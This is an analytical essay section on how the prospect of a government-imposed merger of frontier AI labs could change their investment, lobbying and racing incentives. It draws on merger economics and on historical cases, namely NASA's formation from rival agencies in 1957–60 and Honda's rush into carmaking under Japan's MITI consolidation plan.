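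Suppose the middle firm is worth 80, the smallest is worth 40, and ρ is 0.4. The right-hand side is then 100α. A hired manager with 1 percent of the shares makes the defensive purchase if control is worth more than 1 to them, while a founder with 20 percent does so only if it is worth more than 20. If ρ falls to 0.2, both thresholds double, so a defensive purchase is less likely when the prospect of a merger is remote. Founders usually own more of the company than hired managers do, which makes them less willing to buy defensively, but they may also care much more about control.

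The pattern of mergers depends on the relative sizes of the firms in an industry. When five firms are close in size, one firm's purchase of another to avoid being acquired leaves the others more exposed to takeover, and two unprofitable mergers can prevent the one that would have created value. When one firm is much larger than the rest, no purchase can make a smaller firm too big for it to buy. Smaller firms may then buy others to become more attractive targets and earn a larger premium. Medium-sized firms can have either motive, so the theory predicts that they buy the most.

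Gorton and colleagues tested a related prediction, that firms make more acquisitions in industries with a larger share of medium-sized firms. They used 103,168 yearly observations of American firms from 1983 to 2003 and counted a firm as medium-sized if its assets were between 5 and 30 percent of those of the largest firm in its industry. When the share of medium-sized firms rose by one standard deviation, a firm's chance of making an acquisition the next year rose by 2.2 percentage points, or about 18 percent of the average chance. The effect was much smaller when they sorted firms into five broad industries instead of 48 narrow ones.

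The test supports the link between firm size and mergers but doesn't show that managers were trying to keep their jobs, because it doesn't measure how much they valued control. Louis's 2004 study of American banks, which Gorton and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence of the motive. Banks that became takeover targets and then bought another bank were less likely to be acquired than targets that bought nothing. They also paid higher premiums than other acquirers, and their share prices did worse.

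A mid-sized AI lab in the same position might buy start-ups instead of paying for training runs. That would bring it staff and chips, but it would mostly move people who were already working elsewhere. Growing this way also protects the lab only from corporate buyers that cannot afford a larger target. A government can order even the largest company in the industry to merge, and acquisitions would then help only if officials chose the surviving lab by size.

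### Building to be bought

A trailing lab with little hope of leading the merged body may prefer to be bought at a good price. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that the prospect of being bought can make it worthwhile for a firm to enter a market where it would otherwise lose money. Rasmusen (2003), in a textbook chapter titled *Entry*, gives an example in which a firm would have to spend 300 on capacity to enter an established firm's market. It would earn 299 before that expense if the two competed, so it would lose 1 and should stay out.

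Once the entrant has built its capacity, however, the established firm would rather buy the entrant than compete with it. The two firms earn a total of 598 as rivals but would earn 1,424 if they merged. If they split the gain of 826 equally, the entrant gets 299 plus 413, or 712, which turns its loss of 1 into a profit of 412. The established firm could threaten never to buy, but nobody would believe it. About 600 of the gain comes from running one operation instead of two. The firms have built 60 units of capacity between them, and the combined firm uses only 45. Customers still do better than under an unchallenged monopoly, because the extra capacity leads the firm to produce more.

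By the same logic, a lab that could never make a profit might train a model close to the frontier and sell it cheaply until the leader paid to end the competition. This need not advance the frontier, since the leader already has a better model. Unlike Rasmusen's idle capacity, the trailing lab's chips could be used for research by the merged body, but the computing and staff time that went into the second model would be wasted.

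Rasmusen also found that the strategy works less well if there are many possible entrants. After buying out one of them, the established firm would still face the rest, so it won't pay much for that one. A government that merged every lab at once would remove that limit, and its compensation rules would determine how much each lab received. If it repaid whatever each lab had spent on training, a trailing lab would have a reason to train large models even if nobody needed them.

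### Spending effort on influence

A trailing lab can try to influence the choice of champion instead of building something that others want to buy. Milgrom and Roberts use the term influence costs for what an organisation loses when its members try to sway decisions for their own benefit, including what it loses by trying to stop them. A candidate for promotion may spend time polishing credentials instead of doing the current job well. Managers may hold back or distort information, which leads to bad decisions. An organisation can restrict contact between its staff and decision-makers, but then it loses useful information.

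Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, applied the idea to organisations in decline. They argued that the prospect of layoffs creates influence costs in an organisation with several units, and that these costs would be smaller or absent in a company focused on one business. This helps explain why firms sell off units that do badly, often to companies already in a related business. Once a unit is sold, its staff can no longer lobby the old head office for other units' money.

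A merger of labs would work in the opposite direction, putting several teams that do similar work under one authority, with fewer senior posts than candidates. A trailing lab that expected this might start lobbying early. In the earlier tournament example, an extra month of progress raised the chances of a lab six months behind by 2.5 percentage points. If technical lead decides the outcome only half the time, the extra month adds 1.25 points. Suppose spending the same money on winning officials' trust would add 5 points in the other half of cases. Lobbying would then add 2.5 points overall, twice as much as research. The trailing lab would do less research, but this would hardly slow progress at the frontier.

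Officials could try to limit lobbying by announcing a selection rule in advance, but the labs might not believe they would follow it. Milgrom and Roberts describe managers who would like to promise a promotion to the most productive worker but, when the post opens, prefer whoever looks best qualified for it. Similarly, a government might try to discourage racing by announcing that it will choose the lab with the best safety record, but then prefer the lab with the strongest model when the time comes to choose. Labs that expected this would keep racing.

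The officials would also depend on the labs for much of their information. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the military for information about military spending. Congress knows that the military may distort what it reports, but can't tell real security needs from personal ambition and rivalry between the services.

Influence can also affect technical work after a merger. In the model in *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts* (Fulghieri and Hodrick, 2006), a division head can keep the parent company from selling the division by making it less valuable to outsiders. Suppose a division is worth 5 in its current use and 14 to an outside buyer, or 8 to the buyer if its head has made it hard to separate. If the division were an independent company, its owners would sell in either case, so the head would gain nothing by making it hard to separate. If it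 belongs to a merged firm and adds 4 to the value of the other units, keeping it is worth 9. The head can now save their position by making the division hard to separate, because the firm would then keep it rather than sell it for 8. The firm loses a sale at 14 as a result.

If the division added 10 to the other units instead of 4, the firm would keep it anyway, and the division's head would have no reason to obstruct. A merger can therefore do worse than no merger when its benefits are modest, but not when they are large enough to remove the motive for obstruction. Fulghieri and Hodrick also found cases in which merging reduces obstruction. The head of an absorbed AI lab could similarly protect a team by building training software that only that team can maintain.

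Promising an absorbed company its independence may not keep its staff from leaving. The conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980, intending to run it as a separate subsidiary. Within a year, according to Milgrom and Roberts, Houston had lost 34 percent of its managers, 25 percent of its exploration staff and 19 percent of its production staff. Houston had been paying large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive insisted on one standard of pay for everyone. A lab that expected to lose its researchers after a merger would have less reason to start long projects that only they could finish.

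### When a takeover discourages investment

The owners of a lab may also invest less because they expect to lose part of the return. Suppose a takeover happens with probability *q* and then pays them a fraction, *f*, of what an investment would otherwise have earned. The expected return is multiplied by

(1 − *q*) + *qf* = 1 − *q*(1 − *f*).

If *q* and *f* are both one half, the multiplier is 0.75. An investment that costs $10 billion and would have returned $12 billion now returns $9 billion on average, so the owners drop it.

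The fraction *f* differs between projects. In the bargaining example, the lab received 12 from a merger for a training run worth 16 to it alone, so *f* was 0.75. For the safety work, it received 9 for something worth 4 to it alone, so *f* was 2.25. Timing also matters because a takeover affects only the returns that come after it. If *f* is 0.75 and 90 percent of a data centre's returns would come after the takeover, but only 20 percent of a new product's, the multiplier on total returns is about 0.78 for the data centre and 0.95 for the product. Labs would tend to cut slow projects first and keep those that bring returns within months.

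The control prize works against this loss. By the formula in the first section, with *q* as the chance of a merger, a push to get ahead is worth *q* × *s* × *d* × *C* to a lab's leader. Here *C* is the value of control, and *s* × *d* is how much the push raises the leader's chance of winning it if a merger happens. If the leader owns a fraction α of the company and the push would return *R* without a takeover, the expected merger makes the push more attractive when

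*s* × *d* × *C* > α(1 − *f*)*R*.

The probability of a merger multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A more likely merger strengthens the effect on the leader but doesn't change its direction.

Suppose a founder who owns 5 percent of a firm is considering the same $10 billion investment, with *s* at one half and *d* at one sixth as before. The expected merger makes the founder more eager to invest if control is worth more than $3.6 billion to them. If control is worth between $1.2 billion and $3.6 billion, the founder still wants to invest, but is less eager than if no merger were expected. If it is worth less than $1.2 billion, the founder drops the investment.

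The outside investors have no share in the control prize, so they would vote against a push that turns $10 billion into an expected $9 billion. The founder bears only $50 million of that loss, through their own shares, and gets a better chance of running the merged body. Even a founder who controls the budget may need new money from those investors, and could not pay for the push without it.

In a voluntary purchase at a high price, investors and the founder could swap positions. Investors would want the lab to build whatever raised the buyer's offer, while a founder who wanted to stay independent might prefer projects of no use to the buyer, or a defensive acquisition. Gorton and colleagues cite earlier research finding that acquiring companies' share prices did better when managers owned more of the stock, which suggests that ownership brings managers' choices closer to investors'.

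### How research responds to mergers

The best evidence on research and development (R&D) before a takeover comes from Phillips and Zhdanov (2012), in *R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity*. They studied 11,288 American firms from 1984 to 2006, with 84,471 yearly observations. They compared each firm's R&D spending as a share of sales with the average value of acquisitions in its industry over the previous three years, to reflect what the firm might have expected, and controlled for changes in demand.

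Firms did more R&D when companies in their own industry had been buying one another, and the response was stronger in small firms than in large ones. Purchases by companies from outside the industry had no significant effect. R&D was also higher where the shareholders of earlier targets had made larger gains when the bids were announced. This fits the idea that a small firm has more reason to innovate if a competitor may pay well for the result.

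An active merger market might be a sign of a promising industry, in which firms would do more research anyway. To check this, Phillips and Zhdanov also used share sales that mutual funds were forced to make because their investors were withdrawing money. Such sales push down a company's share price, making it a cheaper target without any change in its business. The check isn't perfect, since a low share price can also make it harder to raise money for research, but that would tend to reduce R&D, so it can't easily explain an increase.

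Their theory predicts that large firms, by contrast, may do less research themselves because they can wait for a small firm to succeed and then buy it. An active merger market could therefore shift research from large firms to small ones without raising the total by much. Frontier labs also differ from the small firms in the study, which could refuse an offer and usually sold at a premium. A government might force a merger on a lab and pay less than the lab was worth.

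Failed mergers help to separate the effects of a takeover from the reasons for it. In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) compared companies acquired in friendly deals with companies whose deals had collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Companies acquired by firms in other lines of business went on to produce fewer and less novel innovations than those whose deals had failed. Seru traced most of the decline to inventors who stayed and became less productive, rather than to inventors who left. However, both groups had expected a merger, so the comparison largely cancels out any effect of that expectation.

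Stiebale's *Cross-Border M&As and Innovative Activity of Acquiring and Target Firms* found that innovation by European companies rose considerably after cross-border mergers, mainly among inventors in the acquirer's country. It tended to fall in the target's country, and the difference between the two was larger when the companies started with more unequal stocks of knowledge. If AI labs followed this pattern, researchers at a trailing lab would have a reason to catch up before a merger even if they had no prospect of a senior post.

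Inventors also seem to wait for a deal to close before they adapt their work to the new partner. In *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of patents by the same inventors before and after their companies were acquired. Once a merger was complete, the inventors' patents became 28.9 to 46.8 percent more specific to the acquirer's technology. Patents showed no such change when companies announced a merger but never completed it. Patents lag behind the work they describe, and inventors may have abandoned joint work when a deal collapsed. Still, the result suggests that labs waiting for a merger would put off building shared safety tools until they knew who their partners were.

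## The American space programme, 1957 to 1960

Between 1958 and 1960, the United States moved most of its civilian space work into one new agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Four public bodies had competed for a leading part in that work:

- The Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, had a rocket team led by Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany.
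- The Navy ran Project Vanguard, the official plan to launch an American satellite.
- The Air Force was building long-range missiles and wanted to put a person in orbit under a plan called Man in Space Soonest.
- The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) was a civilian agency with about 8,000 employees, who mostly did research on aircraft. It had never launched a satellite.

The government chose NACA as the core. By July 1960 NASA had absorbed both the Vanguard team and von Braun's.

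### Before and after Sputnik

A smaller contest had already taken place in 1955, when the Defense Department chose the Navy's satellite proposal, Vanguard, over the Army's. The department then barred the Army from competing. When the Army tested its Jupiter-C rocket in September 1956, observers attended to make sure the Army did not fire the dummy fourth stage and reach orbit before Vanguard. According to NASA's *Power to Explore* (2023), a history of the Huntsville centre, the Army's engineers developed a satellite launcher anyway and justified the work as tests of missile nose cones.

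Vanguard was short of money. Its director, John Hagen, later told the Senate that he had asked for a higher priority in 1955 and received no answer, and that with a higher priority Vanguard could have beaten the Soviet Union into orbit. NASA (2023) judged in an administrative history of its early years that the Army's rejected project might well have produced better results. The government had picked one team early, underfunded it and held back the other, which may be why the United States did not launch the first satellite.

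The Soviet Union launched Sputnik I on 4 October 1957. The incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, was visiting Huntsville that day, and at dinner von Braun promised him a satellite within 60 days. Von Braun's commander, General John Medaris, thought 90 more realistic. The defence department agreed only after the much heavier Sputnik II went up on 3 November. It first told the Army to attempt a launch in March 1958, then moved the date to 29 January at the Army's request.

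The Navy's Vanguard test rocket rose about a yard on 6 December 1957, fell back and exploded. *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age* explains that the Army and Navy teams could not prepare launches at Cape Canaveral at the same time, so each had to wait for the other. On 26 January 1958 the next Vanguard rocket needed a new engine, which gave the Army until about 1 February to launch. Wind stopped one attempt, but the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January, 84 days after getting its orders. The Navy launched Vanguard 1 on 17 March.

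Rivalry with the Navy and rivalry with the Soviet Union both contributed to this launch. The Army had a rocket nearly ready because its engineers had not accepted the Navy's victory, and without that preparation 84 days would probably have been too few. But two years of domestic rivalry had not put anything into orbit. The Army got permission to fly because of the Sputniks; otherwise its rocket would probably have stayed on the ground while Vanguard had its turn.

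### The bids of 1958

On 7 February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to take charge of its space projects, with the armed services as contractors. ARPA was a possible home for the national programme, although officials at first expected the agency to last only a year. All three services sought ARPA's approval for plans to put a person in space.

The Air Force's plan would have cost more than $100 million in the 1959 budget year. The Army wanted $10 million to $12 million for Project Adam, in which a modified Redstone missile would carry a passenger in a capsule about 150 miles up and the capsule would come down in the Atlantic. The Army said it could do this during 1959, sooner than the Air Force could reach orbit. The Navy proposed a craft that would inflate into a glider. According to *Other Means to the Same End*, the Army defended Adam partly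 as a step towards transporting troops and partly as a way to recover prestige lost to the Soviet Union.

Hugh Dryden, NACA's director, told a House committee that Adam had about the same technical value as shooting a young lady from a cannon. Dryden had a stake in the outcome because NACA hoped to run human spaceflight itself. ARPA rejected Adam on 11 July. NASA later bought eight Redstones from the Army for its Mercury programme, and NASA's history of the Huntsville centre describes the early suborbital Mercury flights as very similar to Adam.

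None of the three military plans led to a flight. Domestic rivalry partly motivated them, but the Army and the Air Force also wanted to respond to the Soviet Union, and the records don't show exactly how much of the effort was due to each motive.

NACA relied more on persuasion. Dryden feared that its best people would leave for whichever agency got the space programme. On 18 December 1957 he and NACA's chairman, James Doolittle, invited its younger managers to dinner without their immediate superiors, so that they could speak freely. They overwhelmingly wanted NACA to take on space work. In January Dryden published a plan to share that work among NACA, the Defense Department and two scientific bodies, and in February NACA drew up a plan to grow from 8,000 to 17,000 staff in three years. NACA also had good connections. Doolittle sat on the president's science advisory committee, whose chairman,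 James Killian, was a friend of Dryden's.

NACA also played up its experience, claiming that almost half its work at the time of Sputnik was related to space. The chairman of one of its technical committees put the share at about 55 percent by early 1958. But NACA's own figures for its five main sites, weighted by staff numbers, average about 37 percent. According to NASA's administrative history, nobody stated how NACA decided what was related to space, and the work cost less than $35 million a year. Officials who wanted to compare the contenders would have had trouble checking such a claim.

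The prospect of being chosen did speed up some technical work. Engineers at all NACA sites stepped up their research on spacecraft in April, when Eisenhower sent Congress a bill to build the new agency around NACA. Those at the Langley laboratory in Virginia had started earlier, partly in their own time. Paul Purser, a group leader there, recalled that "we simply assumed we would get the manned satellite project". In March Maxime Faget and two Langley colleagues had presented a design for a simple wingless capsule that suited the Atlas, the only long-range missile close to being ready. *NACA's Metamorphosis Begins* describes this work as early development for what became Project Mercury.

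The Langley engineers hurried because they thought NACA had nearly won and so expected to use whatever they built. But the inventors in the study by Bena and colleagues seemed to wait until a deal had closed. An expected merger may therefore speed up the team that expects to be in charge while the others hold back.

### Why the Army's lead did not decide the outcome

Eisenhower approved NACA as the core of the civilian programme on 5 March 1958, less than five weeks after the launch of Explorer 1. One researcher cited in NASA's administrative history dates the informal agreement to 4 February, four days after the launch.

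The president's advisers had looked at other candidates. In a note of 21 February, S. Paul Johnston, who took part in one of their panels, argued that a completely new agency would take too long to set up. The Atomic Energy Commission had support in Congress but no experience of space. ARPA could have started with little new legislation, but Johnston worried that military interests would outweigh scientific ones and that secrecy would hamper work with other countries.

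In the memorandum that Eisenhower approved, the advisers recommended NACA because it was civilian, had a large technical staff and good laboratories, and had long worked with the military. It was also moving into space research, and its future would be in doubt if it had to stay out. They acknowledged that NACA had little experience of managing large development contracts and could not quickly carry out the demonstrations that national prestige might require. It would also have to draw on the Defense Department's experts, because most American space work had been done by or for the department. The advisers thought new legislation could overcome these problems.

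The Army's technical lead did not win it control of the space programme, because the government could transfer the Army's best engineers to the organisation it preferred. The Army's success made von Braun's team more valuable to NASA but gave them no better claim to run it. Launching Explorer 1 a month earlier would not have changed this, because the government wanted a civilian agency in charge. The racing argument fails here in its premise that a technical lead decides which organisation survives.

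Eisenhower's priorities also weakened the case for choosing the fastest team. At a meeting on 4 February he said he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the moon, because the country had no enemies there. He was wary of expensive projects done for show. Many scientists also opposed military control of space research. NACA may also have been acceptable because it seemed harmless. The Defense Department was used to NACA as a helpful supporting agency and may have expected the relationship to continue.

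NACA's leaders got less from the victory than they might have hoped. A part-time committee of 17 had overseen the agency and chosen its director, which they believed protected research from politics. Budget officials wanted a single head who reported to the president. Some NACA leaders asked friendly members of Congress to introduce bills that would preserve the old structure. They lost, and the Space Act, which Eisenhower signed on 29 July 1958, put one administrator in charge.

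Most people had expected that administrator to be Dryden, but Eisenhower appointed T. Keith Glennan, the president of an engineering college in Cleveland, and made Dryden the deputy. Dryden was nominally a Democrat, and the administration usually gave high posts to Republicans. NASA's administrative history suggests that this may have mattered more than his testimony on 1 August, when he displeased House members by being unwilling to spend large sums on a crash programme with uncertain results. The press did not report their displeasure until 5 August, and by the 7th, when Killian telephoned Glennan, several other people had already turned the job down. The control prize is worth less to every contender if the head of the chosen organisation can lose the top job.

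### What became of the absorbed teams

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 and took in the other groups in stages.

| Group | Date of transfer | People | Place in NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACA | 1 October 1958 | About 8,000 | Headquarters and research centres |
| Vanguard team | 30 November 1958 | 148 | Later part of Goddard Space Flight Center |
| Other Navy rocket scientists | 28 December 1958 | 46 | Later part of Goddard Space Flight Center |
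| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 31 December 1958 | Staff of the California Institute of Technology | Laboratory run under contract |
| Von Braun's division | 1 July 1960 | 4,670 | Marshall Space Flight Center |

NASA had 8,420 employees at the end of 1958, and von Braun's group, which joined later, was more than half that size. The U.S. Army's *Army builds early foundations of NASA space program* (2010) puts the group at about 4,700 people and values the buildings and equipment transferred with it at $100 million.

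The Navy's people fared well in the merger, despite Vanguard's public failure. Several of NASA's senior headquarters officials came from the Naval Research Laboratory, which had run the project. The Vanguard team kept its titles and pay, and at first stayed in the same buildings, so that the satellite work could continue.

In October 1958 Glennan asked the Army for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had built Explorer 1, and about half of von Braun's division. The Army resisted, leaking the request to the *Baltimore Sun* and rallying its friends in Congress. Von Braun and some of his senior engineers spoke of lucrative offers from industry and threatened to resign if anyone split up the team. In December the two sides agreed that NASA would get the laboratory, while von Braun's division would stay in the Army but do work that NASA needed.

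Holding out kept von Braun's team together but probably reduced its influence. While the team stayed in the Army, a group of engineers from Langley took over the planning of human spaceflight at NASA and grew from 35 people to 350 by July 1959. NASA's history of the Huntsville centre cites a view that von Braun's people "had missed their chance to run the whole mission" by staying with the Army for that first year. When they joined NASA, their main job was to build large rockets for missions that others were already planning.

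By then the Army could hardly afford to keep them. Their most important project was Saturn, a rocket ARPA had approved in August 1958 that was far more powerful than anything the Army needed for its missiles. Even the smaller Jupiter was becoming hard to justify as artillery, according to the U.S. Army's *Army turns over ballistic missiles to the Air Force and NASA*. Herbert York, the Defense Department's head of research, believed that the Army was spending money on space that its ground forces needed, and in April 1959 he issued an order to cancel Saturn.

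Medaris and von Braun concluded that their space work would end if they stayed, and that they would be better off at NASA than in the Air Force. That autumn Thomas Gates, the acting defence secretary, and Glennan recommended the transfer in *Memorandum From Gates and Glennan to Eisenhower*. They wrote that the military had no clear need for such large rockets and that one agency should be responsible for them. They promised continuity in the group's leadership. Eisenhower approved the move on 21 October 1959.

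The change of owner disrupted planning for Saturn. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes a study of the rocket's upper stages that lost influence once people knew about the transfer. NASA took over technical direction in November and started another study. But York's order had put the project in doubt, so the transfer probably saved Saturn time overall. The final move, in July 1960, caused little upheaval. Von Braun stayed in charge, the team stayed in Huntsville, and one engineer, James Kingsbury, recalled that the only difference was a green stripe on the pay cheque.

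Differences in working methods took longer to settle. Von Braun's team preferred to design, build and test rockets itself, a practice known as the arsenal system. NASA staff had warned Glennan that the aircraft industry considered this system hopelessly outmoded, and they advised taking over the Army's people and facilities but not its methods. The Huntsville centre nevertheless kept a strong tradition of building things itself until NASA moved towards contractors as the Apollo moon programme wound down. NACA had spent almost all its money in its own laboratories, but NASA's large projects required outside contracts, which many researchers at the Ames laboratory in California disliked the prospect of managing. Over time, NASA moved closer to the Air Force's practice of giving most development work to industry, although the Air Force had lost its bid to lead.

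### How the case differs from a merger of AI labs

All the contenders for the space programme were public bodies funded by the same government. The Defense Department could stop the Army from launching a satellite. Until the end of 1958, the president could transfer space projects to NASA just by informing Congress; after that, Congress had 60 days to object. NASA paid nothing for von Braun's division. A frontier lab, by contrast, has shareholders who would expect compensation and could sue, and customers who might leave during a reorganisation.

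The mission was also easier to define. NASA took civilian space exploration, while the Defense Department kept projects such as reconnaissance satellites. Even then, officials argued for months about who would run human spaceflight, which both sides wanted. A frontier AI model can serve companies, scientists and soldiers at once, so a government would find it harder to separate civilian from military work.

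The difference from AI that matters most for speed is how long the contenders have to prepare. Only five months passed between Sputnik I and the choice of NACA, too short a time to develop a new large rocket. The Army could bring a launch forward only because it had been working towards one for years. Combining the groups took much longer, almost 28 months from the choice of NACA to the transfer of von Braun's team. AI labs that saw a merger coming years ahead would have time to train several generations of models before the government chose.

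## Honda and Japan's plan to merge its carmakers, 1961 to 1964

In May 1961 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) proposed to sort the country's carmakers into three groups and bar new companies from the industry. Honda, Japan's largest motorcycle maker, had never sold a car. It hurried a small truck and a sports car to market in 1963 so that it would count as a carmaker before the ban took effect. Parliament let MITI's bill lapse three times, and the ban never took effect. In 1965 eleven Japanese companies were making passenger cars.

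### The plan and the bill

Japan had agreed to open its markets to imports, and MITI's officials doubted that its carmakers could survive against General Motors and Ford. They thought too many firms were sharing a small market. Toyota and Nissan made 83 percent of the country's passenger cars in 1950 but only 59 percent in 1960, according to *A History of Japan's Government-Business Relationship* (Genther, 1990). The officials expected fewer firms, each building more cars, to have lower costs.

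The plan would have divided carmakers into three groups: two firms making ordinary passenger cars, two or three making special types such as sports cars, and two or three making minicars, with engines of about 360 cc. No firm could build another group's cars. MITI named no companies, but Genther thinks that only Toyota and Nissan would have stayed in the first group. By early 1962 MITI was preparing a bill that would have required carmakers to get its permission for new production, but it never submitted the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

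A different bill, covering several industries, did reach the Diet. MITI's Enterprises Bureau began drafting it after August 1962, according to *カルテル法制史における昭和30年代後半の法による許容の展開* (Hirose [廣瀬], 2024), a history of Japanese cartel law. Under the January 1963 draft, representatives of industry, the banks and the ministry would set standards for each designated industry together with outside experts. If the ministry approved, companies could then agree to divide up product types, limit their equipment or pay a competitor to leave the business. Mergers would get tax breaks and an exemption from antitrust law.

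Ministers limited the bill to five years but were slow to decide which industries it would cover. In early March 1963 they were still considering about ten, including sugar. On 19 March they settled on cars, special steel and organic chemicals other than fertilizer, and the bill went to the Diet six days later. The session ended on 6 July without a vote. MITI tried again in a week-long session in October and in the session from January to June 1964.

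People called MITI's bill the "Bill Without A Sponsor" because hardly anyone outside the ministry wanted it. The antitrust agency thought existing law was flexible enough. The finance ministry feared officials would end up directing bank lending. Keidanren, the main business federation, accepted the bill only with conditions because it wanted companies to coordinate among themselves, without government officials. MITI was divided too, and in July 1963 opponents of the bill replaced its main supporters in the Enterprises Bureau.

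In December 1962 a committee that included the carmakers' presidents endorsed mergers and a law to restrict new manufacturers. A few weeks later, the carmakers backed away when discussion turned to specific companies. Genther concludes that the policy failed because no company was willing to be eliminated.

### Honda's rush

Honda's *Launching the S360 and T360 / 1962* describes an urgent order to the company's engineers in January 1962 to build two small sports cars and two small trucks for a dealers' meeting. The deadline was 15 April, later moved to 5 June to suit the opening of Honda's new racing circuit at Suzuka. The engineers found that their air-cooled engine was not good enough and switched to a water-cooled four-cylinder engine. They finished at midnight on 4 June. The next day the founder, Soichiro Honda, drove the S360 sports car around the unfinished circuit.

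| Date | Honda | MITI |
|---|---|---|
| September 1958 | Sets up a car development team | |
| January 1959 | Completes its first prototype car | |
| Autumn 1959 | Completes a sports car prototype | |
| Summer 1960 | Completes a truck prototype | |
| May 1961 | | Announces the three groups |
| January 1962 | Orders the show vehicles | Is preparing a car industry law by about this time |
| June 1962 | Shows the S360 | |
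| August 1962 | | Wins an advisory committee's approval and starts drafting the wider bill |
| March 1963 | | Sends the bill to the Diet |
| August 1963 | Launches the T360 truck | |
| October 1963 | Launches the S500 sports car | Fails to pass the bill a second time |
| June 1964 | | Fails a third time |

The T360 therefore went on sale 19 months after the urgent order and the S500 after 21, though the S500 may have taken longer. Mizukawa (水川, 2012), in *二輪自動車産業における寡占体制形成（８）*, a study of the motorcycle industry, gives the S500's launch date as October 1963 but adds in a note that production delays held up sales until January 1964.

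Honda never sold the S360 and replaced it with the larger S500. According to Honda's *The Road to Producing Automobiles*, the change was partly a response to the expected bill, because a 360 cc truck and a 500 cc car would qualify the company in two of MITI's groups. A body engineer remembered that management also wanted a sports car it could sell abroad, because Japan had few buyers for one. According to Mizukawa, Honda replaced the S360 because changes for mass production had raised its weight from 530 to 675 kilograms, which was too much for the small engine.

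### How much of the haste the bill explains

Honda's histories seem to have merged several threats into one. They present the urgent order of January 1962 as a race against the bill, which MITI had not yet begun to draft. The grouping plan existed by then, and the separate car law, which would have required newcomers to get permission, dates from about the same time. The terms Hirose sets out for the January 1963 draft of the wider bill include no such requirement. Honda still had reason to worry, because agreements among established carmakers could have made entry difficult, and the December 1962 report had asked for a law against newcomers.

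Honda had built sports car and truck prototypes before MITI announced the groups, so the threat also doesn't explain why it wanted to make cars. Its R&D centre had hired nearly fifty engineers in 1957 and 1958, and its dealers wanted something to sell in winter, when motorcycle sales fell. Mizukawa attributes both Honda's and Suzuki's entry into carmaking to the skill in small, powerful engines they had gained from motorcycle racing.

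MITI's plan helps explain the timing. In December 1959 Soichiro Honda warned against rushing into car production before the cars and factories were ready, but two years later the company was doing roughly that. According to Genther, MITI asked unofficially in late 1962 whether Honda was planning a specialty car, and the question made the company hurry more.

None of these accounts gives the launch date Honda would have chosen without the plan. One rough guide is its first dedicated car factory, at Sayama, which completed its first car on 1 December 1964. If Honda had waited for that factory, it would have started selling about 16 months later than it did. But it designed the factory using lessons from the T360 and S500, so without the early start Sayama might have opened later too.

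In a 1983 interview, however, Soichiro Honda said that MITI's interference had delayed the company's plans by at least a year. Both claims could be right, because Honda could have rushed a car to market and still been late with a sound version. By Genther's account, Honda launched its first passenger car before fully testing it, then had to withdraw and redesign it because of technical problems.

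### What the rush produced

Honda had no car factory in 1963, so it spread the work among its motorcycle plants. Workers at Suzuka built the bodies and sent them to Saitama to be assembled into the T360 or to Hamamatsu for the S500. They did many important jobs by hand, which raised costs. Honda now concedes that its early entry left it without a solid base in production technology.

The truck sold well after a slow start. According to Mizukawa, Honda made 1,339 mini trucks in 1963, 16,677 in 1964 and 37,472 in 1965. By then it made 9.4 percent of Japan's mini trucks and had nearly caught up with Suzuki. The T360 cost about 18 percent more than the cheapest Suzuki and Mazda trucks, but its engine produced 30 horsepower, compared with 13 to 21 for its rivals. Honda eventually sold more than 100,000 T360s.

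The S500 did much less well. Honda stopped making it in September 1964, six months after introducing the S600, a version with a larger engine. The enthusiasts' page *1963 Honda S500* gives the company's output as 136 vehicles in 1963 and 5,210 in 1964. These figures must leave out the trucks, and the 1964 total probably includes many S600s. The quick replacement fits Genther's report of a redesign, although Honda's own histories don't mention a withdrawal. There is no comparable report of trouble with the T360, but it is hard to tell how unreliable the S500 was without failure rates for either model.

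Honda's real success in passenger cars came with the N360 minicar in March 1967. It accounted for 29 percent of minicar production that year, more than any other make. Its designers had rejected the four-cylinder engine of the S360 and T360 from the start as too big and heavy, and used a simpler one based on a motorcycle engine. The rush therefore gave Honda's workers useful experience in making cars, but the four-cylinder engine was of little use for the N360.

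In a tournament like the one Lazear and Rosen described, every improvement raises a contestant's chance of winning. Honda, however, was trying to qualify, which required it to be making cars when the rules took effect. Once it had a truck and a car on sale, a better gearbox or another six months of testing would not have made it more eligible. The merger never happened, but the plan still brought vehicles to market sooner. Because it rewarded being in production, testing and factory methods suffered. AI labs might behave similarly if they expected a government to include in a merger only companies that had released a model above some benchmark score by a certain date.

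The threat may also have led other carmakers to improve their products. Honda built the S360 in a hurry and never sold it, but Mizukawa argues that its announced 33 horsepower forced other minicar makers to raise theirs from 16 or 17 to between 20 and 25.

MITI's later policy for petrochemicals shows how wasteful a qualifying rule can be. To keep small firms out, MITI raised the minimum size of a new ethylene plant from 100,000 tons a year in 1965 to 300,000 in 1967. Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, found that companies built plants large enough to qualify, and that MITI, which also overestimated growth in demand, kept approving them. The industry had far more capacity than it could use during the 1970s.

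### What the other carmakers did

Toyota and Nissan, the likely winners, stayed neutral on the grouping plan because they disliked how much government control it involved. Hino, which had just finished a large factory, wanted to keep newcomers out. The association of small-car makers offered to have its members stay out of cars over 1,000 cc for the time being if they could keep working on advanced engines.

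Most of the established carmakers also sped up. Toyota's *Liberalization of Car Imports* recounts how carmakers hurried to expand their factories, redesigned their cars repeatedly and cut prices by about 10 percent in 1963 and 1964. But they were preparing to compete with foreign cars, which Japan admitted freely from October 1965, so they would have had to hurry even if MITI had never proposed any groups. Honda's case is clearer evidence of the plan's effect, because the plan threatened to shut it out altogether.

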